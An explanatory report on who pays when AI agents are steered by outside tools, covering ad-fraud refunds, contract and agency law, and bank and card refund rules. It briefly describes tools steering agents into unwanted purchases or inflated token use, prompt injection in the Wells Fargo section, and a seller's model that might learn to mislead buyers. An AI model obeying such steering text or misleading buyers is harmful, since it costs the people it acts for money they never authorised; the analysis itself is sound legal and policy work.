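The Media Rating Council, an industry body that sets standards for measuring audiences and accredits firms that meet them, issued its first guidelines on invalid traffic in October 2015. It replaced them in June 2020 with its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum*. The council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that "cannot always be discerned" (*MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid*, 2025). A network can therefore remove a charge without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

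The standards divide invalid traffic into two classes, according to *What is GIVT and SIVT?*, a post by Botman, which sells fraud detection. Firms can identify general invalid traffic, such as known bots and visits from data centres, with lists and routine checks. Sophisticated invalid traffic requires more advanced analysis. The 2020 update also made accredited firms disclose more, including their decision rate, according to the Media Rating Council. The decision rate is the share of traffic that a firm can classify.

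Another kind of fraud is selling advertising space under a false name, such as by passing off an obscure site as a well-known newspaper. The IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, created two public files to make this harder. In ads.txt, a site owner lists the companies allowed to sell its space. In sellers.json, an advertising exchange or similar intermediary lists the sellers it represents. A buyer can compare the two before paying.

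| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google's invalid-click count | How many clicks the filters removed | Which clicks they missed |
| Media Rating Council accreditation | That a firm's methods passed an audit | Whether it classified a particular click correctly |
| ads.txt | Who may sell a site's space | Whether the site's visitors are human |
| sellers.json | Who sells through an intermediary | The visitors, and any seller listed as confidential |

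An authorised seller can still send bots to its own site. The two files are most useful for identifying who is in the chain of payment, information that refunds also depend on.

### Later suits over refunds and unwanted clicks

Advertisers aren't automatically refunded for a fake click when the site owner is denied payment for it. OpenClassActions' *Google Ads Class Action Settlement* describes a case on behalf of advertisers who got no refund for clicks even though Google had withheld the site owner's payment for them. According to Top Class Actions, the case covered advertisers billed between December 2013 and April 2022.

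Other suits concerned clicks that may have been genuine. In *Woods v. Google LLC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Google agreed to a $100 million settlement fund. According to a notice authorised by the court, one group of advertisers had paid for clicks from outside the locations they had selected. Those visitors may have been interested in the product, but the advertisers hadn't asked to reach them. Unlike the 2006 credits, the fund was "non-reversionary", so unclaimed money would not go back to Google.

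Google's *NOTICE OF FILING A MOTION TO APPROVE A SETTLEMENT AGREEMENT* describes a proposed settlement in Israel under which Google would pay eligible advertisers 33 percent of what they spent on certain pages, including parked domains, which are web addresses with little or no content of their own. Google doesn't admit liability. A flat percentage is easy to calculate and avoids classifying individual clicks, but it overpays advertisers who got good value from those pages and underpays those who got none.

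### Did the checks work?

Nobody has a reliable measure of how much advertising fraud these checks prevented. Tuzhilin warned in 2006 that published rates of invalid clicks were "guesstimates at best", because nobody could establish the true number. In 2017, Google was still giving refunds for fake traffic, mostly on video advertisements. Morris (2017) reported that as much as 11 percent of all web traffic had proved to be fraudulent. That figure measures traffic rather than spending, and advertisers may never have been billed for some of that traffic.

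The same distinction mattered in a 2025 dispute. Adalytics, a company that analyses online advertising, reported that bots had received advertisements for the US Navy and the government site healthcare.gov. Some of these bots identified themselves as bots, so they should have been easy to exclude. Code in the Navy's advertisements also referred to a DoubleVerify charge for avoiding bots. DoubleVerify is a firm advertisers pay to check their traffic.

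DoubleVerify replied that it removes bot traffic from its clients' billable totals, even if a bot has already received the ad. It also said that more than 90 percent of the examples came from a single bot that doesn't identify itself, according to Campaign Asia. The Media Rating Council sided with the verification firms. It discourages filtering bots before an ad is sold because fraudsters could learn from the results how to evade detection, according to MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report*.

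Both sides could be partly right, as MediaPost noted in another article. A bot can appear in the delivery log and still be missing from the final bill. Settling the question would require matching the logs to invoices and refunds. Some advertisers also complained to AdExchanger that they pay verification firms part of the price of each advertisement whether or not the bot filter works.

Everyone who produced the evidence had an interest in what it showed, or had a client who did. The parties to the Lane's Gifts case hired Tuzhilin, and DoubleVerify was defending a service it sells. Adalytics is an advertising technology vendor, according to the Media Rating Council. They may all still be right, but their interests are a reason to want billing records that an outsider can check.

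### How far the comparison applies to agents

The advertiser corresponds to the agent's principal, the site showing the advertisement corresponds to the tool operator, and the advertising network corresponds to the marketplace. Like the advertiser, the principal pays for events that an outside party can multiply, although the money moves differently in the two cases.

| | Advertising | Agents |
|---|---|---|
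| Who pays for each event | Advertiser | Principal |
| Who can multiply events | Site owner, rival or bot | Tool operator, or an intruder on its server |
| Who sends the bill | Network | Model provider or broker |
| Who shares in the revenue | Site owner | Usually nobody on the tool's side |
| Who holds the main log | Network | Host |

An advertising network can punish a dishonest site owner by withholding the owner's share of the revenue, but a tool marketplace has much less to withhold. At one cent per search, the operator of the invented firm's search tool earns $1,900 over 10,000 tasks, while the longer results cost the firm an extra $18,240 in tokens. Taking back everything the operator earned would recover only about a tenth of the firm's loss, and if the tool were free, there would be nothing to take back.

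The marketplace that lists a tool and the company that bills for the model are also often separate. Google could both expel a site and cancel the charges for its clicks, but a marketplace that removes a tool can't cancel a model provider's bill unless it also sells access to the model, as Anthropic does, or has an agreement with the provider.

Refunding tokens is also more expensive than refunding fake clicks. When Google cancels a fake click before paying the site owner, it gives up revenue but saves the owner's share, and the click used almost no computing. If Google has already paid the owner, it has to recover the money or absorb the loss. A model provider can't recover the computing it has already used. If computing accounts for half of the provider's price, a full refund of the firm's $18,240 would leave the provider with a $9,120 loss.

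Google's practice of crediting every click from an expelled site would be especially expensive for a model provider, which would have to refund all the tokens from a removed tool, including those that helped agents complete their tasks. Tuzhilin found that advertisers' trust was worth far more to Google than the revenue it gave up on invalid clicks. A model provider might also decide that small refunds are worth making to keep its customers' trust, but each one would cost it more than it cost Google.

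Deciding which tokens to refund is also harder than deciding which clicks to refund. An accidental second click has no value to the advertiser, so Google can cancel the whole charge. With a 4,000-token search result, the agent may have needed only 800 tokens, or the other 3,200 may have saved it another search. A rule for tool results would need different limits for a weather report, a legal judgment and a web page, whereas the double-click rule needed only one cut-off, measured in fractions of a second.

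In other ways, a tool dispute is easier to investigate. A firm can rerun its own tasks, whereas nobody can rerun a stranger's visit to a website to find out what they intended. If the firm operates its own host, it can also keep every tool result and model input, while Google's advertisers saw only daily totals. But a firm with a single $1.82 loss has no more reason to investigate it than a small advertiser had to investigate a 45-cent claim.

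A length limit for tool results doesn't have to be secret, unlike a click filter, because fraudsters who know how a filter works can design fake clicks that pass it. A tool operator who knows about an 800-token limit can comply only by returning shorter results, which is what the firm wants. The operator could still split one long answer across several calls, so the marketplace would also have to limit the total length across calls.

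The invented firm's problem is closer to the location clicks in the Woods case than to the fake clicks in Lane's Gifts. The Woods advertisers had selected where their visitors should come from, so they could check each charge against that instruction without having to prove dishonesty. The firm, however, never set a length for its search results, so it has no such instruction to check its charges against.

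## Is the principal bound by what a steered agent agrees to?

If a tool steers an agent into placing an order, the principal is usually bound by it, even if the principal never approved the purchase, because the law mostly treats an agent's order as the principal's own. To escape the deal, the principal generally has to point to something the seller did or knew, or to a contract term that shifts the risk.

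### A tool, not a legal agent

"Agent" has a narrower meaning in law than in software. A legal agent is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal, under the principal's control and with a duty of loyalty. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law. DeMott argues that AI agents can't be legal agents because they aren't persons. She regards them as tools that developers create and users deploy, however independently they work.

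If the software is a tool, an order it places is its user's order. A US appeals court recently reasoned similarly about computer access in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over a shopping agent. The court held that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

With a human buyer, the outcome would depend on authority. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and what those instructions reasonably imply. Apparent authority covers what a seller reasonably believes the agent may do because of the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose a firm tells a human buyer to spend at most $500 on a market report, and the buyer orders one for $900. The buyer had no actual authority to place that order, but the firm may still have to pay if it gave the buyer an account and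 a payment card that led the seller to believe the order was allowed.

DeMott suggests that apparent authority could help settle who is liable for an AI agent's actions. Mik replies that the idea may be unnecessary, since the user of a tool is liable anyway. Apparent authority also requires the seller to perceive two parties, an agent and a principal, and Mik doubts that people see a company's software as separate from the company. When two programs deal with each other, there may be no one who perceives either party.

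The two approaches can lead to different results if the publisher knows about the $500 limit. Under agency law, a seller who knows that a buyer is exceeding its authority can't hold the principal to the deal. If the buyer is only a tool, the firm needs another rule, such as the law of mistake, to reach the same result.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the firm finds the $900 report, learns how the agent came to order it and then uses it for a client, it will probably have to pay.

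Treating software as a legal agent could harm the principal. The law generally assumes that a principal knows whatever its agent knows about the job, and a research agent may read hundreds of pages for one task. If one page mentioned that a subscription renews automatically, the seller could argue that the principal knew. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify lawsuits, but Mik is wary of it because it was made for human memory and it is hard to establish what a language model "knows".

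### Can an individual undo an agent's error?

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the rule on automated contracts, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The lack of human knowledge or review therefore doesn't by itself prevent a contract, but other law still determines its terms and whether a party can cancel.

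Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10* lets an individual undo an error made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. An example is a person who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly notify the other side and take reasonable steps to return what they received. They also can't have used it or benefited from it. The seller can't exclude this right in its terms.

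The outcome is less clear when a tool steers a person's own agent into ordering 100. On a narrow reading, section 10 doesn't help, because the individual made no error. The act distinguishes individuals from electronic agents, and section 14 has separate rules for two programs dealing with each other and for a program dealing with a person. If the drafters had wanted section 10 to cover errors by a buyer's program, they could have used those terms to say so.

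A broader reading treats the agent as a tool. If the order counts as the individual's act, an error in it should arguably count as the individual's error, as it would if a faulty keyboard had added a zero. It seems unfair to hold people to an order as if they had placed it themselves but deny them a remedy because the agent placed it.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. Section 10 requires an error that the individual made while dealing with the seller's program, and someone who delegated the whole purchase never dealt with that program. Even a person who mistakenly tells their own agent to buy 100 made the error while dealing with their own software. The section also requires the individual to return the goods to the "other person", which suggests that the program must belong to the seller. The section could therefore cover a mistake made while using a shop's own AI assistant.

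The invented firm would have trouble cancelling the order on either reading, because it isn't an individual and none of its employees placed the order. Many online shops also show a confirmation page, and a steered agent may confirm. Where section 10 gives no right to cancel, the parties' contract and other law govern the error.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) completed a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to adopt. Under the Model Law, as under section 14, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Under article 6, an offer or acceptance also isn't invalid merely because the program that made it relied on changing information, such as a market price. A principal therefore couldn't escape a purchase just by showing that its agent had acted on a tool's latest prices.

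Article 7 covers how to attribute a program's actions. The parties can agree on a procedure for this, for instance by accepting a marketplace's rules. Otherwise, the article attributes the action to the person "who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected.

The official guide, UNCITRAL (2025), lists several factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. All three would normally point to the firm. A tool operator might count as the real user if it took over the agent completely and used it to buy goods for itself, but probably not if it only influenced what the agent bought for the firm.

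Attribution doesn't settle who bears the loss. Article 8 can release the user, but UNCITRAL put it in square brackets to show that countries can leave it out. Under this article, the seller can't rely on the agent's action if two conditions are met:

- The user couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

According to the guide, article 8 covers results affected by third-party interference, so it can apply to a steered purchase. The guide also ties the first condition to the particular action and its circumstances. This helps the firm if a seller argues that everyone knows AI agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, because the firm can know that in general and still not expect an order for 500 copies of one report.

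The second condition is harder to meet if the seller had nothing to do with the steering. Article 8 also doesn't determine who has to prove what. Any agreement between the parties overrides it, so a seller could exclude it in its standard terms.

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL (2026) has no column for it in its status table, dated 1 September, and the six enactments it lists for 2025 were all of other model laws. These records may miss some national laws with similar rules. In September 2025, the Commonwealth adopted a digital trade law that its members can copy, partly to help them adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. Canada hasn't done so, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

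### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Companies can agree on similar rules by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms for this purpose, drafted at the European Law Institute with UNCITRAL. The 28 May draft covers only contracts between businesses, and the institute hasn't approved it. The project will also cover consumer contracts and runs until March 2027, according to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

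The draft gives three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome". To see how they differ, suppose the firm and a publisher agree that their programs can buy and sell reports for up to $500 each, and that each user can set a lower limit. The firm tells its agent to stay below $300, but a tool steers the agent into ordering a $400 report.

| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Does the $400 order count? |
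|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | No, because the contract allows reports up to $500 |
| Isn't one the parties could reasonably expect from this kind of system, given its purposes | Arguable |
| Departs from the limits or objectives the user set under the contract | Yes, because the firm's limit was $300 |

The last definition protects the firm best, but the publisher may be unable to see the firm's limit, so it would probably resist this definition or ask the firm to disclose the limit before trading.

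Under the draft's attribution term, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The draft offers four versions of an exception.

| Version | When the user is released | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The outcome is unexpected, as the contract defines it | Nothing |
| B | The user couldn't reasonably expect the action, and both parties agree to release it | Notify the other party promptly and review the action together |
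| C | The outcome is unexpected, as the contract defines it | Notify the other party promptly, whether rejecting the action or accepting it |
| D | The outcome is unexpected, as the contract defines it | Notify the other party promptly or lose the right |

Version B gives the firm little more than a right to ask, because the publisher can refuse. Version C lets the firm keep an unexpected purchase that turns out to be a bargain, which could be unfair to the publisher. The prompt notice requirement limits how long the firm can wait to see whether the price moves.

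None of these versions mentions interference by a third party. The drafters discuss it only in their comment on the definitions, where they note that a broad meaning of "unexpected outcome" would include it. The narrowest meaning would cover only surprises that result from the system's ability to learn. A steered agent may simply have followed the text a tool gave it, without malfunctioning or learning anything new. A firm that wants protection against steering would do better to name it in the contract.

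Unlike article 8, versions A, C and D don't require the seller to have known anything. An innocent publisher could therefore lose a sale, though it would have accepted that risk when it signed. But the terms bind only companies that agree to them, so they wouldn't help with a one-off purchase from an unfamiliar shop.

The terms could also backfire if the contract lists which systems the parties can use. In one version of the draft, a party that uses an unlisted system has to cover the other side's losses and can lose the exception for unexpected outcomes. If the firm connects a new search tool to a listed agent, the publisher might argue that the agent is no longer the listed system.

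### Mistake and misrepresentation

Without such terms, the firm has to rely on ordinary contract law, which varies by country. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, lets a party cancel a contract over its own mistake only if the mistake concerns a basic assumption and makes the deal materially worse for that party. It also requires either that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (grossly unfair).

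A party can't cancel a contract over a mistake if it accepted the risk of being mistaken. A seller could argue that the firm accepted that risk by letting an agent buy things without review. The firm could reply that it accepted the risk of ordinary errors but not of deception by the seller.

The rule on misrepresentation applies when a false statement persuades someone to agree to a contract, the statement is fraudulent or material, and the person was justified in relying on it. A statement can be material because the speaker knows it is likely to persuade this particular recipient. That could matter if a seller uses text that it knows will persuade AI agents, even though no human buyer would believe it.

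Some steering involves no false statement. "Buy the annual subscription before you continue" is an instruction, and "many customers prefer the subscription" may be true. The instruction might imply that the task requires a subscription, but the firm would have a better case if the tool had returned a clearly false statement, such as "the publisher no longer sells single reports."

Both rules depend partly on what a party believed, yet nobody at the firm knew about the order. If the agent's acceptance counts as the firm's, the agent's reliance on a false statement should arguably count as the firm's too. The Model Law's drafters considered a rule for such cases. One suggestion was to look at how the user had designed the program and put it into operation, but the drafters left the question to judges.

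### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract?

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another digital currency, for when the exchange had too few orders to work out a normal price.

In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its supply of outside prices, and most orders disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's software then automatically closed other customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about the fallback price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

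The court ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim. The programs always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had neither realised that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price nor meant to exploit such a mistake. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

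The choice of test could decide a dispute over a steered purchase. Suppose the firm's agent orders 500 copies of one report from a shop whose software accepts every order automatically. The firm would probably lose under the majority's test, because the software's programmer may never have thought about mistaken orders. It would have a better chance under Lord Mance's test, because a person looking at the order would probably suspect an error.

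The majority's test is also hard to apply to a language model, which can respond in ways its developer didn't foresee. A seller's model might learn to mislead buyers because that increases sales, even if nobody at the seller intended it. The buying firm would then do better to claim misrepresentation, because a material false statement can be grounds for cancelling a contract even if nobody meant to deceive.

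### When the seller runs the steering tool

Suppose the agent needs a report that the publisher sells for $400. The publisher also runs a catalogue tool, which falsely lists the report as available only with a $4,800 annual subscription, so the agent buys the subscription.

A contract can form without human review, but the firm would have a good case for cancelling it. The publisher made a false statement that mattered to the purchase, and it would struggle to blame its own software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Mik notes that the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

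If someone at the publisher wrote the false statement to win extra sales, the firm could also claim mistake, even under the majority's test in *Quoine*. In a country that had enacted article 8, the firm could have another defence, because the publisher knew that the firm didn't expect to pay for an unnecessary subscription.

The firm still needs evidence of what the tool returned, and it should stop using the subscription as soon as it discovers the problem. If it keeps downloading reports, the publisher can argue that the firm has accepted the deal.

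### When the seller is innocent

Suppose the false statement came from an independent search tool, and the publisher didn't know about it. The *Restatement* also lets a party cancel because of an outsider's misrepresentation, but the firm can't cancel if the publisher acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the false statement, and has already given value or materially relied on the deal.

If the firm notices the order within an hour, before the publisher has supplied anything, it may still be able to cancel. After a month of access to the reports, it would probably have to pay unless the publisher had reason to suspect a problem. A claim of mistake also usually depends on whether the publisher had reason to know of the mistake, and one ordinary subscription would give it little reason to suspect one.

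If the publisher pays the search tool's operator a commission, the firm could argue that the operator was acting for the publisher, which would make the publisher responsible for the false statement. A commission alone may not prove that, since the operator could be an independent advertiser.

Consumers in the European Union may get more protection under the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation on unfair commercial practices that the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Legal 500 explains that article 26 would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only certain contracts or none. The agent would always have to ask if its provider was paid for proposing the contract or had another conflict of interest.

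Legal 500 describes this duty as depending on the interests of the agent's provider, so it might not apply when only a separate search tool receives a commission. The proposal isn't yet law, and article 26 wouldn't protect the invented firm because it is a business.

If the firm can't cancel, it still owes the publisher the money. It may be able to recover its loss from the tool's operator or seek a refund through its card issuer, but those claims depend on different rules.

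### When the agent only uses more tokens

A publisher that lied can't fairly complain about losing the sale, and an innocent one may at least have seen an odd order. When a search tool's longer results raise the firm's cost per task from $0.58 to $2.40, the model provider usually has even less reason to suspect a problem, because the requests it fulfills are of ordinary size and come from a valid account.

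The firm also has no new contract to cancel. It agreed to pay for model use before the tool's update, and nobody misled it when it signed. Each model call is a request under that contract, and article 7 would attribute the request to the firm just as it would an order for a report.

Cancelling would normally undo the whole exchange, but the firm wants to keep its research and pay less for it. Even if section 10 applied to an agent's errors, the firm would fail its conditions, because it can't return the computing that the provider has already used and it has benefited from the answers.

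Article 8 could apply because it covers actions taken to perform an existing contract as well as new orders. But the firm would have to show that the provider knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect such long results. The provider's terms could also override article 8. AWS's standard agreement, for example, makes customers responsible for activity they never authorised.

The firm would have a stronger argument if the provider also ran the search tool, as Anthropic does with its web search, because the company collecting the extra money would also have caused the extra cost. The firm could strengthen its case by telling the provider about the fault and asking it to block further calls. Even then, the firm would have to show that the provider had broken a promise or acted in bad faith under their existing contract. Arguing that it had never agreed to pay for tokens wouldn't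 be enough.

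## When can a bank or card issuer be made to refund an agent's payment?

A principal who can't cancel a purchase may still get a refund from the bank or card issuer that paid for it. The refund depends mainly on whether the principal authorised the payment, which is a separate question from whether the purchase contract is binding. If the contract is binding, the seller can still demand its money after the bank has refunded the principal. A principal can also have good grounds for cancelling the contract but no claim against the bank.

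Refund rights help when a steered agent makes an unwanted purchase, but they rarely help when it runs up a bill for model tokens. The principal has already agreed to pay for token use, so the card issuer has little reason to treat a larger charge as unauthorised.

In the United States, a consumer's rights depend on the method of payment. Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

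### Debit cards and bank transfers

Under Regulation E, as quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E*, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* includes debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer as access devices. Under the official commentary, the exclusion applies even when the person exceeds the authority given. If someone lends a co-worker a debit card to buy lunch and the co-worker also buys a television, the cardholder has to pay for both.

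Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* calls it a "significant grey area" whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this exclusion. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software alone doesn't seem to qualify. At first sight this helps the consumer, because the exclusion covers only persons.

But the main definition also requires that a person other than the consumer make the transfer. If the agent is only the consumer's tool, the consumer made the transfer and has no claim to a refund. If the company that provides the agent counts as that other person, the exclusion applies because the consumer gave the company access to the account. Either way, the consumer probably bears the loss until the bank receives notice to stop the agent's transfers.

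A consumer might do better to argue that the tool's operator initiated the payment by taking control of the agent. The consumer never gave the operator a card or password, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. This argument is stronger for a hijacked agent than for one that bought the wrong product after reading a misleading description.

Lawyers who advise the industry disagree about the risk to banks. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warns that banks could have to cover agents' mistakes, such as an order for 260 chicken nuggets. Lande suggests a consumer might claim that a promise the agent wouldn't do such a thing tricked them into handing over card details. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, takes the opposite view. It states that the law presumes a payment is authorised once the consumer has supplied the credentials, even if the agent exceeds what the consumer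 intended. Goodwin's reading fits the official commentary better, though Lande's argument could still work if the agent was fraudulent from the start.

### What a consumer can lose to a thief

The consumer has a much stronger claim if a thief steals the login from the agent's provider and uses it directly. The thief is a person other than the consumer, and the consumer never gave the thief access.

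The consumer's liability then depends on how quickly they notify the bank, as *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains. A consumer who does so within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. A consumer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer can have unlimited liability for later ones.

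Suppose the thief makes a single $400 payment. A consumer who notifies the bank promptly would get at least $350 back. Now suppose the consumer learns of the theft on Monday, the thief makes the payment on Thursday and the consumer calls the bank on Friday. The consumer could then lose the full $400, but only if the bank shows that an earlier call would have prevented the payment.

A bank can't raise these limits by contract or because the consumer was careless. It also has to act fairly quickly. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, the bank normally decides within 10 business days. If it needs more time, up to 45 days, it provisionally credits the disputed amount, but it may withhold the credit if the customer doesn't send a written complaint when asked.

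### Credit cards

For credit cards, Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A consumer who gives an agent a working card and a shop account may well lead the seller to believe the agent is allowed to buy, so Goodwin thinks a payment is arguably authorised even when the agent exceeds its instructions.

Regulation Z also lets a consumer dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to make the payment. This right doesn't cover complaints about the quality of something the consumer has accepted, and the consumer must send the card issuer written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

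The issuer has to investigate and, if the dispute succeeds, credit the consumer. In practice, the merchant bears the loss through a chargeback, in which the issuer takes the payment back through the card network. A merchant with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. Goodwin warns that consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to report it as a delivery failure.

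### A $400 subscription instead of a $40 report

Suppose a consumer tells an agent to buy one report for $40. According to a search tool's result, the publisher sells the report only with a $400 annual subscription, so the agent buys the subscription.

| Payment method and claim | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Debit card: the agent exceeded its instructions | No refund, because the consumer gave the agent access |
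| Debit card: the consumer had already told the bank to stop the agent's transfers | Refund, unless the consumer benefited |
| Credit card: unauthorised use | Probably no refund, because the agent had apparent authority |
| Credit card: not accepted, or not delivered as agreed | Possible refund, if the consumer rejects the subscription promptly or the publisher didn't supply what it offered |

The benefit condition could prevent a refund even after the consumer has withdrawn the agent's authority. If the subscription includes the report and the consumer downloads it, the bank can argue that the consumer benefited. The consumer would do better to leave the subscription unused, ask for the full $400 back and buy the report separately.

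With a credit card, whether the consumer gets a refund may depend on who ran the search tool. If the publisher ran it, the consumer can argue that the publisher offered the report on false terms. If the tool was independent, the publisher delivered exactly what the agent ordered, and the consumer has to argue instead that they never accepted the report. A refund would then make an innocent publisher lose the sale, while the operator whose tool caused the mistake would pay nothing.

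Regulation Z also lets cardholders raise some contract claims against the card issuer, but only for purchases of more than $50 and after a good-faith attempt to settle with the seller. The purchase must generally have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, a condition that is hard to apply to an agent's online order.

### What the card networks add

Card networks typically promise that consumers will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, which improves on the $50 and $500 limits. But that promise doesn't settle whether an agent's mistaken purchase counts as unauthorised.

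Visa and Mastercard have recently issued rules or guidance for payments by agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that provide these payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated and record each transaction. A signed record of the instruction would make it easier to show that an agent exceeded a price limit. Compliance probably protects a company from network fines, but customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding their instructions.

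Records don't help much when the instruction left something out. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the agent's provider could point out that nobody stated it. The $40 report is an easier case if the consumer set a price than if they wrote only "get me this report".

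### New terms at the big banks

In October 2026, Citi said it didn't allow outside AI agents to log into customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America was limiting access while it worked out who would be liable for payments that agents authorise, and that JPMorgan Chase also said it would block agents. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The banks also have a commercial reason for caution, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

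Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you", according to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Under the agreement as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), customers are responsible for monitoring their agents, and the bank doesn't check whether an agent acted on manipulated inputs. These include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Under these terms, the customer would therefore bear the loss if a tool steered an agent into a payment.

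These terms change less than they seem to for consumers who gave an agent their login, because Regulation E already makes them bear most of the loss. The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes new Citi terms that hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent. If a thief uses a login stolen from the agent's provider, however, Regulation E's limits should override such a term for a consumer account. Wells Fargo's liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", which allows the same result.

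Wells Fargo also requires customers to keep proof that they withdrew an agent's authority. Consumers should notify the bank as well as the agent's provider, because only notice to the bank ends their responsibility under Regulation E. Switching the agent off in its app may not be enough.

### Who should bear the loss?

In November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a conference of The Clearing House, a banking industry group, that the company behind an AI agent should pay when the agent exceeds its user's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reports that banks may know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

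The attorney's proposal has a clear advantage over chargebacks, which can take money from a seller that did nothing wrong. It makes the agent's provider pay, and the provider can test how easily tools mislead the agent and add a confirmation step for large purchases. But the provider would also pay for false information from somebody else's tool, and it could respond by blocking unfamiliar tools or asking users to approve every purchase. The rule also works only when the instructions are clear enough to judge whether the agent exceeded them.

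Bank associations have mostly warned about gaps in the rules. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* reports that the Consumer Bankers Association and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the question of liability under existing law in a white paper. Banks could face many more disputes and higher reimbursement costs if agents often exceed their instructions. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and outpace consumer protections.

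Some companies want to settle the matter through industry standards. In June 2026, the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards presented a white paper with Meta that draws on the law of agency and uses recorded instructions to define what an agent may do. The event announcement, FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), presents this partly as a way to get ahead of "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention". Such standards could improve the evidence in a dispute, but they can't reduce consumers' rights under Regulations E and Z.

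US regulators haven't agreed on an approach. Federal banking agencies spent 2026 placing agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). New York's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said in a speech that she wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in December regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair.

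### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A record that someone used the right card or password doesn't necessarily prove consent. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer can lose up to €50 if a thief used a lost or stolen card, or the whole amount if the payer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The UK has similar rules, with a limit of £35 instead of €50.

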